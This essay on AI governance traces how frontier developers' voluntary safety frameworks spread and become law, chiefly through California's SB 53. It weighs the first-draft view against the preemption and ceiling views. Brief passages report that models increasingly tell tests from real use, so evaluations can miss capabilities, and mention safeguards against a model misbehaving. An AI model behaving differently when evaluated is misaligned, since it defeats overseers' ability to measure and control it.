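# How voluntary AI safety practices spread between firms and become regulation

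## What the practices are and what it means for one to become binding

Frontier developers are the small number of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Since 2023 the major ones have adopted safety practices that no law then required. They test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and they publish documents setting out what they will do if a model has one. Other companies copied the practices, governments gathered them into joint pledges, and since 2025 legislators have made parts of them compulsory. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting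 to turn some of it into legal duties.

California is one such jurisdiction. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### Frameworks, thresholds and evaluations

A safety framework is a company's published document saying which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Its core is a conditional rule. An invented example:

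> If a model can guide someone with a year of college biology through making a known pathogen, we will not release it until outside testers have spent four weeks trying, and failing, to get that guidance out of it.

The framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model can guide a beginner to a pathogen. This level of dangerous ability is the capability threshold. To learn whether a model has reached it, the company runs model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do.

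Real frameworks follow the same pattern with more hedging. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. OpenAI then wants safeguards in place before release. A model is Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. In that case, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough. The framework is meant for harms on the scale of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

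Companies have difficulty establishing whether the "if" in such a rule has been met. They cannot give a beginner a laboratory and wait to see whether a weapon comes out, so they measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to satisfy new laws, says that some tests can rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a good result on them does not show that it has, and OpenAI makes the final call by "holistic judgment". Bengio and colleagues add that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so an evaluation can miss a capability that a model has.

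### Soft law and what can become of it

Soft law is the legal term for written expectations that no court or regulator can directly enforce, including codes of conduct, private standards, best practices and public pledges. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, expected AI governance to depend on soft law for some time, because the technology changes faster than regulators can write rules and spans the jurisdictions of many agencies. He called soft law a second-best solution, and his list of its defects is still useful. Only responsible companies comply. The wording is often too vague to measure compliance. A company can also use a code to make a problem look handled when it is not, which he called "whitewashing".

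He also thought soft law has more force than its definition suggests. An insurer can refuse to insure a company that ignores a code, a business partner can insist on certification, and a government can use its existing powers against deceptive business practices.

Hardening is the change of a soft-law practice into an enforceable requirement. Diffusion is the spread of a practice or rule in which one adopter's choice affects the next one's. For example, safety frameworks diffuse when a tenth company writes one because nine others have, but not when ten companies each write one because they separately noticed the same danger. A practice can diffuse without hardening, and legislators can harden a practice that only a few companies follow.

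Either process can end in box-ticking, where documents and procedures pass inspection but don't affect any decision. Suppose two companies publish the pathogen rule above and run the four weeks of testing. One would postpone its launch if the testers succeeded, while the other has already fixed the date and would find a reason to keep it. If the testers fail at both companies, the two will have the same paperwork and act the same way. An observer could distinguish them only if the testers succeeded, which is a large part of why box-ticking is hard to study.

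### Bindingness comes in degrees

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a study of international agreements, classifies rules on three scales rather than dividing them into binding and non-binding.

Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds the actor. Texts whose drafters expressly deny any intent to be bound have the lowest obligation, and unconditional duties have the highest. Many commitments fall in between, such as promises to "endeavor" and treaties with escape clauses.

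Precision is how clearly a rule specifies the conduct it requires. A 50-mile-an-hour speed limit is precise. A ban on reckless driving is much less precise, and some rules are so general that nobody can say whether a given act complies.

Delegation is the extent to which the parties have given a third party the power to interpret the rule, settle disputes about it and perhaps add to it. It ranges from plain bargaining, through mediation and arbitration, to courts where private citizens can bring cases directly.

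A rule can rank high on one of these scales and low on another. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, is binding and precise but delegates little authority. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, is binding but vague, and it works because courts have clarified its meaning over many years. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is moderately precise, but its signatories deliberately made it non-binding.

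Abbott and colleagues deliberately left stringency and compliance out of their scales. A rule can therefore count as fully binding even if it requires very little. They excluded compliance because a definition of law that included obedience would make it impossible to ask whether law produces obedience. They also warn against assuming that a more precise rule constrains more. For example, drivers who normally go 50 mph and take "drive slowly" to mean 40 will go slower under that instruction than under a 55 mph limit.

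### One sentence, scored twice

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework that it does not deploy models that reach a High threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". (This wording is from version 2, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document by August 2026.) SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. OpenAI has named its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under that law. In a similar sentence there, OpenAI writes that if the risk left over after safeguards is above acceptable levels, it does not deploy the model unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk".

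| | As a company promise, 2025 | As a commitment under SB 53, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low | High, with an easy exit |
| Precision | Low to medium | Low to medium |
| Delegation | None | Medium |

Obligation changes the most. In 2025, only reputation, and perhaps consumer-protection law, held OpenAI to its commitments. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 doesn't require any particular reason for the change, whereas the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests lets a state withdraw only if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

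Making a practice binding hardly changes how precise it is, because the statute uses the company's own wording. OpenAI describes its thresholds in some detail, and the biology tier in the newer document repeats the older definition of High almost word for word. Neither document specifies how much reduction in risk is sufficient. The newer sentence is arguably a little looser, since it applies when OpenAI finds the remaining risk unacceptable, whereas the older one applied as soon as a model crossed a threshold. But it is broader in one respect, because it adopts the law's definition of catastrophe, which starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

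The 2025 arrangement delegated no authority outside the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, OpenAI's leadership could accept or reject them, and a board committee oversaw the process. A court can now decide whether OpenAI kept its commitments, but only if California's Attorney General sues, because SB 53 lets no one else seek the penalty. The law also doesn't give any agency the job of approving frameworks or specifying in detail what they must contain.

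This combination of a binding but vague rule and remote court enforcement was tested early. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its Preparedness Framework required against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI answered that these safeguards applied only when a model combined cyber skill with the ability to operate independently for long periods, and conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". The framework's text gives this reading only weak support. It mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risk, but the entry listing the safeguards has no such condition.

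The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Until a court rules, OpenAI's own interpretation is the working one. This fits Abbott and colleagues' argument that where courts and agencies are weak or seldom used, the actors governed by an imprecise rule mostly interpret it themselves. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the law's requirement is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

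OpenAI still keeps the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, including for practices that go beyond the law, and treats the newer text as a compliance document, meaning a framework a company publishes to satisfy a statute. Anthropic makes the same split, stating in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it will address legal requirements that exceed or differ from the policy in separate documents. A practice can therefore become binding through a company's compliance document while remaining voluntary in that company's own policy.

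### Chronology, September 2023 to December 2026

- **September 2023:** Anthropic adopts its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework.
- **December 2023:** OpenAI (2023) publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies promise at the AI Seoul Summit to write and publish frameworks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53*.
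- **2025:** Twelve companies publish or update frameworks during the year, by the count of Bengio and colleagues.
- **29 September 2025:** California enacts SB 53.
- **19 December 2025:** Anthropic becomes the first major developer to detail how it will comply, as noted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
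- **28 May 2026:** OpenAI (2026) publishes its compliance document for California's law and the European Union's code of practice.
- **29 September 2026:** Six US companies sign a voluntary White House accord on AI safety, described by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*.
- **December 2026:** Six companies agree to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports.

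### Three views of the process

On one view, companies voluntarily try out tests and safeguards, others adopt the workable ones, and legislators then write those into law. A House of Lords committee had this sequence in mind in 2018 when, as Marchant recounts, it proposed an ethical code for AI that might later become the basis for a statute. Anthropic said it endorsed SB 53 because the bill "would formalize practices" that many developers already followed. The State of California reasoned similarly in the act's findings, which state that the major developers had made frameworks an industry best practice but that their reporting was too uneven to rely on.

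A rival view is that pledges delay laws or keep them weak, because a government that can point to a promise has less reason to legislate. The 2026 White House accord could support either view. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of its terms as "police yourselves". But according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was at the same time considering whether to make the accord binding.

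The remaining view is that companies adopt the form of a practice without changing their behaviour. They come to resemble one another on paper (sociologists call this isomorphism), but what they do differs from what they have written down (decoupling). If this is right, the timing of a law matters less, because the law may make binding a practice that exists only on paper.

The three accounts can overlap. For example, a pledge could delay a federal statute and also supply the text for a California one. But the accounts differ on three questions that evidence can help answer.

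If companies copy a safety framework because it helps them catch dangerous models, that supports the view that voluntary practices are a first draft of regulation. There is less reason to think they copy the substance of the framework if they adopt it because investors, governments or newly hired staff expect them to have one.

It is hard to tell whether pledges hasten law, because nobody can observe what California would have done in 2025 without the Seoul pledges of 2024. Other industries that regulated themselves first offer a longer record.

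Making a practice binding can strengthen or weaken it, because a developer that faces a penalty for breaking its own framework has a reason to keep its promises but also a reason to make vaguer ones. Which effect is larger probably depends on who writes the binding text, who may interpret it, and how easily the company can change it.

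## The view that voluntary practice is the first draft of law

The people who designed the first safety frameworks expected laws to follow. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, made the basic case in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). An RSP is another name for a safety framework. METR thought that good RSPs, widely adopted, would make an AI catastrophe much less likely, but it didn't expect promises alone to be enough. Readers worried that the post seemed to offer RSPs in place of regulation, so METR edited it a month after publication to say that it does not intend them as a substitute, "now or in the future".

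METR mainly wanted RSPs to give the world practice. In 2023 nobody had settled which evaluations to run, how often to run them, or which safeguards each dangerous ability required. A company could try an answer and change it within months. METR hoped that several developers would adopt RSPs, that outsiders would compare and criticize them, and that the developers would sort out practical problems by following their own rules. Regulators could then start from working procedures and hire people who had run them. METR thought outsiders would probably ask for higher standards than the developers had set for themselves.

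Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, extended it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment is the conditional rule at the core of a safety framework, together with a promise to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on such a rule, because those who expect dangerous models next year expect it to force precautions soon, while those who think such models are decades away expect it to require little more than testing. He described the early commitments as prototypes, many of which might look ill-conceived within a year or two. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he argued that companies should build risk management as they build products, by releasing early versions and improving them.

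METR credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the thinking behind RSPs. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) expected RSPs to make effective regulation more likely, and wrote that he would have "significant reservations" about them if he thought they made it harder.

### The argument in four steps

Put together, the case runs as follows:

1. AI companies know more about their models than governments do.
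2. A company that tries a safety practice finds out what it costs and whether it is feasible.
3. Legislators can copy the parts that work.
4. Companies that already follow the practice lose little when it becomes law, and they gain because the law also binds their rivals.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives elicitation as an example of what companies know. To elicit the most a model can do, testers may need to reword the task, give the model tools or train it further. The best method differs from model to model, so a developer's own staff are usually best placed to find it. A government that fixed one method in a regulation could easily underestimate what the next model can do.

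A voluntary trial can show whether safeguards are feasible and what they cost. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, which are meant to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and to make the models harder to steal. They include classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the models' answers. When Anthropic reviewed its policy in February 2026, it judged the safeguards feasible at reasonable cost (Anthropic 2026).

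*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes the work that Anthropic's classifiers required, none of which a legislator could have learned about from a proposal on paper. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. Partner companies that sell access to the models had to run the same classifiers. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy, believes the company would not have done all this without something like a responsible scaling policy.

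Voluntary practice has also shown that a model's risk can be hard to measure. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. On the first-draft view, it is useful to discover these problems before legislators write a capability threshold into a statute.

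In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Peter Wildeford (2025) describes the route from company policy to law as a cycle. A company writes an internal policy. Governments then bring companies together to make joint pledges with broad goals, and the methods that work become industry best practice. If too few companies follow these practices, or the practices prove inadequate, the government makes them compulsory and may add to them. Wildeford cites aviation as a precedent, because airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations before US regulators built formal rules on them. As a warning, he cites the National Environmental Policy Act, a US law whose reviews can take more than four years and have delayed clean energy projects.

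Most earlier soft law on AI would have made a poor first draft of legislation. *Soft law 2.0*, from Arizona State University, counted 634 AI soft-law programs published by the end of 2019, and 79 percent were principles, recommendations or strategies. A principle such as "be transparent" gives a legislator little to copy into law and little basis for estimating costs. A safety framework is more useful because it names tests and the responses to their results.

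Karnofsky's 2024 timetable put formal industry standards and outside audits before regulation. He thought practices might be mature enough for standards in about two years, after which policymakers could base rules on them. California enacted SB 53 only a year after he wrote. This is still partly consistent with his view, since he had also suggested that governments push companies to write their own commitments while it was too early to prescribe the content.

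Companies that already test their models carefully might support a law requiring it. Suppose two companies are about to launch similar models, and proper testing costs $20 million and takes a month. If only one tests, it spends the money and its rival reaches customers first. A law requiring both to test adds nothing to the careful company's costs and removes its rival's advantage. Wildeford comes nearest to making this argument. He calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each is tempted to cut corners, and he compares AI rules to labor laws.

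Until such a law exists, a careful company risks losing ground to less careful rivals. METR therefore suggested an escape clause that would let a developer keep building more capable models if its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including pressing for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

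A company gains from a law that requires what it already does, but it has much less reason to support one that requires more. METR and Christiano both wanted the law to require more, and the view's supporters don't really resolve this tension.

### The race to the top

Anthropic added that companies could influence one another through a "race to the top", in which competition gives them reasons to strengthen their safeguards rather than weaken them to save time and money. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it had published its policy because it wanted all frontier developers to adopt similar ones. It hoped these policies would become industry standards or inform laws.

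In 2026, Anthropic counted this part of the plan as a success. By then, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union had begun to require them. But Anthropic was judging its own influence, and the order of events alone can't show that its policy led to the other frameworks or the laws.

Anthropic was more critical of the rest of its plan. It had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but the biology results were so ambiguous that it had only a weak case. It also found that the US federal government had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards it had imagined for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide. For example, the research organization RAND describes the security needed to stop the most capable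 state hackers as "currently not possible".

### Beginning with principles

If practice is still immature, legislators have to decide how much of it to write into law. Schuett and colleagues treat this as a choice on a spectrum from principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to rules that name the exact test a developer must run. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier and less expensive to enforce, but they adapt less well than principles, so they go out of date, and they invite box-ticking.

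They apply this to nine safety practices, one of which is having a safety framework. They conclude that a legal duty to have one should stay abstract for now, for four reasons:

- The risks are poorly understood and changing quickly.
- Attempts to set capability thresholds have only just begun.
- Nobody has established best practices for dangerous-capability evaluations.
- Experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities.

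An abstract duty would require developers to maintain a framework and would describe its purpose and main parts. A specific one would set the thresholds and specify when to run which evaluation. Schuett and colleagues don't think legislators, regulators or standards bodies can yet write the specific version well. The companies have most of the expertise, as well as private information about what the models can do and how well the safeguards work. Official bodies may also be too slow to keep the text current. Schuett and colleagues suggest the law could be at least as specific as the pledges companies made in Seoul in 2024.

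They don't recommend abstraction everywhere. Governments already know roughly what information they want from developers, for example, so reporting duties can be quite specific.

The proposal also depends on two other parts. Regulators and independent third parties would closely watch how companies apply the principles, and governments would urgently hire people able to do this. Before releasing a system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. As best practices emerged, the regime would move toward specific rules.

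Schuett and colleagues insist on oversight because they assume that companies' incentives differ from the public interest. SB 53 follows the first part of their plan more closely than the second, because no agency has to approve the frameworks.

Regulation can also develop in the opposite direction. Schuett and colleagues note that US nuclear regulators began with concrete rules written by their own experts and later moved toward principles. This works only if the government already has experts who can write the rules.

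### Trust but verify

California's legislation also rests on a different argument for acting early. The expert-written *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* first outlined the "trust but verify" approach. Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues explain the reasoning behind this approach in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53.

They start from what they call an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act too soon may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, serious harm may come first. A disclosure law is meant to ease this problem by producing the missing evidence. Companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies check the companies' claims and collect reports of serious incidents. Legislators can then use what they learn to write the next law.

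METR expected voluntary practice to supply most of the lessons before regulation arrived, but under "trust but verify" the first statute is itself an experiment. So far, the verification part of this approach is less developed than the trust part. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 should not be the last word, and that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

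### What would count against the view

If voluntary practice is a first draft of law, laws should come sooner or go further where companies have adopted frameworks, and they should end up requiring more than the companies volunteered. Karnofsky hoped that if political will was strong, legislators would treat voluntary practice as a "floor". Evidence that companies' frameworks gave governments a reason to wait would count against the view, and Christiano has said it would undercut his support for the frameworks.

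The rules should become more specific as companies learn. Anthropic's 2026 revision fits this expectation awkwardly because it turned some plans for reducing risk into public goals that the company grades itself on, rather than hard commitments. Companies with good frameworks should also support laws based on them, and lobbying against such laws would weaken the fourth step of the argument.

Karnofsky's version is harder to test because he also thought voluntary policies might be the best anyone could get if political will was weak, so his view is consistent with both strong laws and no laws. His claim that RSPs make regulation easier can still be tested, but only by comparison with what would have happened without them.

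Whether this view has succeeded also depends on what kind of law counts. In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one defender of RSPs wrote that the case for them had depended heavily on their becoming regulation, and that this was now "extremely unlikely". Yet SB 53 was already in force, and Anthropic was citing it as an achievement. The commenter presumably meant laws that would make a company stop when its safeguards fell short, but SB 53 lets each company decide that in its own framework.

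Even if the view's logic is sound, AI may advance too quickly for voluntary practice to become law in time. Wildeford points out that aviation had decades to turn practice into rules, while AI capabilities can change greatly in two or three years. He also notes that other industries learn from accidents. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapse killed 78 people in 1911. If the first major AI failure is catastrophic enough, nobody may get the chance to turn its lessons into law.

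The view depends most on the first companies' practice being worth copying. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that it was. He is unsure whether the work on classifiers was worth the effort, and he worries that the policy's focus on preventing theft of the models drew attention away from ordinary security improvements. Staff also disagreed about whether the ASL-3 security standard covered theft by technically skilled employees with authorized access. A law that copied the standard in 2024 would have been unclear on the same point. One critic, replying to Christiano, objected that Anthropic had invented its own approach to risk management when more comprehensive methods already existed.

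Much of the favorable evidence comes from people close to the companies. Karnofsky disclosed in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He has been unusually open about what failed, and these ties don't make his argument wrong, but they do make outside checking more important. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators can judge a framework more easily than they can write one. If they can't, legislators will have to rely on the companies' word about which practices deserve to become law.

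## The view that pledges delay law or keep it weak

Christiano supported safety frameworks because he expected them to make regulation easier. Critics expect the opposite, and they make two claims. The delay claim is that governments put off legislating when they can point to a pledge. The ceiling claim is that legislators act, but copy the companies' own standard and require nothing more. Either claim can be true without the other. California, for instance, might have passed a law sooner, but a weaker one, because companies had already written frameworks.

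### Paying to avoid a law

A company may take on an expense voluntarily to avoid a larger one that a law would impose. Economists call this strategy preemption, and *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models it for pollution. In the model, consumers can push for a law, but they have to spend time and money learning about the problem, organizing and lobbying. Companies act first. If they cut pollution enough on their own, a law would add too little to justify the campaign, and consumers don't start one.

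Suppose a safety law would cost the AI industry $100 million. It has a 40 percent chance of passing, so the industry's expected cost is $40 million. A pledge would cut the chance to 10 percent and the expected cost to $10 million. The industry should be willing to spend up to $30 million on the pledge, though it will spend less if a cheaper pledge works equally well.

The pledge lowers the public's chance of getting the law, but the public gains whatever precautions the companies take. If the law would prevent $150 million of harm, its expected value to the public is $60 million without the pledge and $15 million with it. The voluntary precautions must therefore be worth at least $45 million to leave the public no worse off. The table adds the pledge's costs and benefits to those expected from the law.

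| | Industry's expected cost | Public's expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $40 million | $60 million |
| Pledge that costs $10 million and prevents $15 million of harm | $20 million | $30 million |
| Pledge that costs $20 million and prevents $60 million of harm | $30 million | $75 million |

The industry saves $20 million and the public loses $30 million under the cheaper pledge. Both are better off under the more expensive one, because the companies have found precautions that prevent more harm per dollar than the law would.

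In the original model, Maxwell and colleagues identified conditions under which preemption leaves both companies and consumers better off, once the cost of fighting over the law is counted. This happens because consumers in the model choose whether to campaign, and they give up only if the voluntary cleanup is at least as good for them as a campaign would be. My numbers leave out that safeguard and assume that even a poor pledge lowers the chance of a law.

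Maxwell and colleagues also studied toxic chemical releases, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases where the threat grew. Preemption can therefore involve real changes in conduct, at least while the threat lasts.

Critics of AI pledges have to show that the model's assumptions fail for AI. One doubtful assumption is that the public can tell what a pledge is worth. Even Anthropic couldn't establish from its biology tests how dangerous its models were, and outsiders know less. People may also settle for too little. In the experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, fairly modest environmental programs made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when a whole industry took part.

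Companies also have to agree on who pays for the pledge. If ten companies would share the law's cost equally, the lower chance of it passing saves each of them $3 million, including any that contributed nothing to the pledge. Each would therefore prefer that the others pay. A joint pledge makes it easier to see which companies aren't contributing, so companies that want to prevent a law have a reason to recruit their rivals.

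### When a promise becomes inconvenient

Preemption benefits the public only if companies keep their promises after the threat of a law has passed. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would break them, because safety frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher treats this as a prediction that has come true. She writes for the Midas Project, the group that accused OpenAI of breaking its framework.

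Hermle and Leicht argue that even an honest developer will follow its safety framework only while it can afford to, because nobody outside the company can enforce the framework. Training a frontier model takes enormous sums, mostly from large technology companies and investors who expect a return. These backers are unlikely to fund a developer that might shelve a finished model for safety reasons that go beyond its legal liability, and a developer that shelved one would lose money and computing power to less careful rivals.

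UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by the economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which competition to develop advanced AI can lead companies to favor speed at the expense of safety.

Hermle and Leicht pointed to Meta, which had no published framework at the time and, in their view, had not suffered politically or commercially for it. This fits the problem of free-riding, since Meta could benefit from its rivals' restraint. It fits less well with the idea that companies made pledges to avert a serious threat of regulation, because such a threat should have put some pressure on Meta to join them. But Meta had just promised to write a framework when it signed the Seoul pledge.

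Hermle and Leicht probably overstate how easily a company can abandon a promise. Doing so may lose it the trust of its staff and of governments, and may revive the campaign for a law. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but it had already built the classifiers that its policy called for and judged them affordable. Hermle and Leicht's argument is strongest for the expensive parts of a framework, which are also the parts that a law would be most useful for enforcing.

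### How the companies' standard becomes the limit

Hermle and Leicht thought that writing a framework into law would create another problem. To enforce it, a government needs the power to check compliance and stop a release. The government would then be writing an ordinary AI safety law, but starting from an outline of what the companies want. Companies have reason to propose rules that they can evade, that suit their own technical strengths, or that hurt their competitors. Hermle and Leicht accepted that the companies have expertise but saw no reason why a democracy should need an industry's agreement before regulating it.

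A critic who replied to Christiano under *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its own regulation. The critic thought that a law based on Anthropic's framework would make people feel safer without making them safer.

The earlier example shows why companies might support such a law. Suppose the industry has already spent $20 million on its pledge, and legislators offer to make the pledge compulsory. The new law would cost the companies almost nothing extra. If it also ended the debate over the stricter law, it would remove the remaining 10 percent chance of having to spend $100 million. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is weak evidence for either view, because it is consistent with both this calculation and a sincere wish to hold its rivals to the same standard.

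Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, pointed out in 2025 that SB 53 makes a company keep its commitments but doesn't "require any level of sufficiency" in them. ARI argued that a company could comply by writing, in effect, that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. ARI also noted that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a serious danger it discovers in a model already in use, and that without routine checks, the Attorney General would mostly have to learn of violations from journalists or whistleblowers.

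An analysis for the California State Assembly largely supports ARI's reading. According to the analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The word "whether" suggests that a developer could comply without managing those risks.

California had considered a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) explains that it would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The Attorney General could have sued for damages if a developer's carelessness caused such a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 replaced it without that duty. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) describes the decision to leave out the earlier bill's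 safety requirements as political rather than technical. SB 53 itself became weaker between its early drafts and its final version. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, early drafts let the Attorney General write rules updating the law's definitions, but the final version only has a state department recommend changes to the legislature.

New York may have followed a similar path. In 2025 ARI praised the version of the RAISE Act that the state legislature passed, because it required reasonable safeguards and prohibited releases that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. After New York and Illinois had joined California in passing frontier AI laws, ARI wrote in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law required a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

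This history shows that the laws are weak by ARI's standard, but it doesn't show that pledges made them weak. California's legislature passed SB 1047 after Anthropic, OpenAI and others had published frameworks and signed the Seoul pledge, so the pledges didn't stop legislators from demanding more. Ordinary lobbying could have produced the same retreat. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, in Transformer, reported that companies also resisted the weaker bill, SB 53, though more quietly. They would have had little reason to resist it if it had placed no burden on them. To support the ceiling claim, critics need evidence that legislators settled for less because the companies' frameworks were available to copy.

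Congress could also make SB 53 a legal ceiling by adopting its approach nationally and prohibiting states from requiring more. ARI wrote its 2025 critique to oppose using SB 53 as a federal standard, partly because Congress can take years to update a law that California could amend much sooner. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. That would leave companies with fewer requirements than they have under SB 53.

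### Whether anyone can write a better standard

Defenders of light rules share Schuett and colleagues' doubt that legislators can write detailed standards yet. One such defender is Dean Ball, a policy analyst who criticized SB 1047 and later joined the White House science office. Gallagher reports Ball's view that SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules is arguably a strength.

Ball and Ramakrishnan use SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 training operations to illustrate the difficulty. The threshold was becoming outdated as a measure of which models mattered before the bill could take effect. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by reasoning longer before giving them. Its smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

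A law that covered only companies whose models had shown dangerous behavior could backfire, because it would give companies a reason not to look for that behavior. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation to produce better evidence first, which is also the aim of "trust but verify". Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 on similar grounds.

Stanford Law School's article argues that disclosure probably won't be enough, since financial disclosure didn't prevent the 2008 crash and nutrition labels haven't ended obesity. That is a high standard, because a rule can help without solving the whole problem. But the examples do support the article's narrower point that disclosure also needs enforcement and performance standards.

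A government regulator might not remove this limit either. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that officials who know less than the companies will tend to defer to them. Other industries, such as law and health care, might also lobby the regulator to protect them from competition with AI. And Congress might not pay for the expertise the regulator needs. Ball gives the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has lacked the money and modern computer systems to enforce US export controls on AI chips properly, even though the controls often have bipartisan support.

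These arguments are much stronger against a law that names specific tests and numbers than against a general duty to take reasonable care. Courts could work out the meaning of such a duty over time, as they did with the Sherman Act, but a company may learn what the duty required only after someone has been harmed and sued.

Someone other than legislators or AI companies could also write the technical standards. Gallagher points to US accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Ball proposes that governments license several private bodies, which would compete to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball and ARI disagree partly about who has the expertise, and partly about whether a company should be able to opt out. Ball would make participation voluntary,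 while ARI wants mandatory standards that the government ultimately sets.

### What the view predicts

If pledges delay laws, we would expect companies to strengthen their pledges when a strict law looks likely and relax them when the threat recedes. We would also expect officials who oppose legislation to cite the pledges as a reason, and laws to come later where pledges are strong than in otherwise similar places or industries without them.

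If the ceiling claim is right, duties that go beyond the companies' frameworks will tend to be dropped from bills before they pass. Companies will support bills that copy their frameworks, oppose those that demand more, and favor national laws that prevent states from going further.

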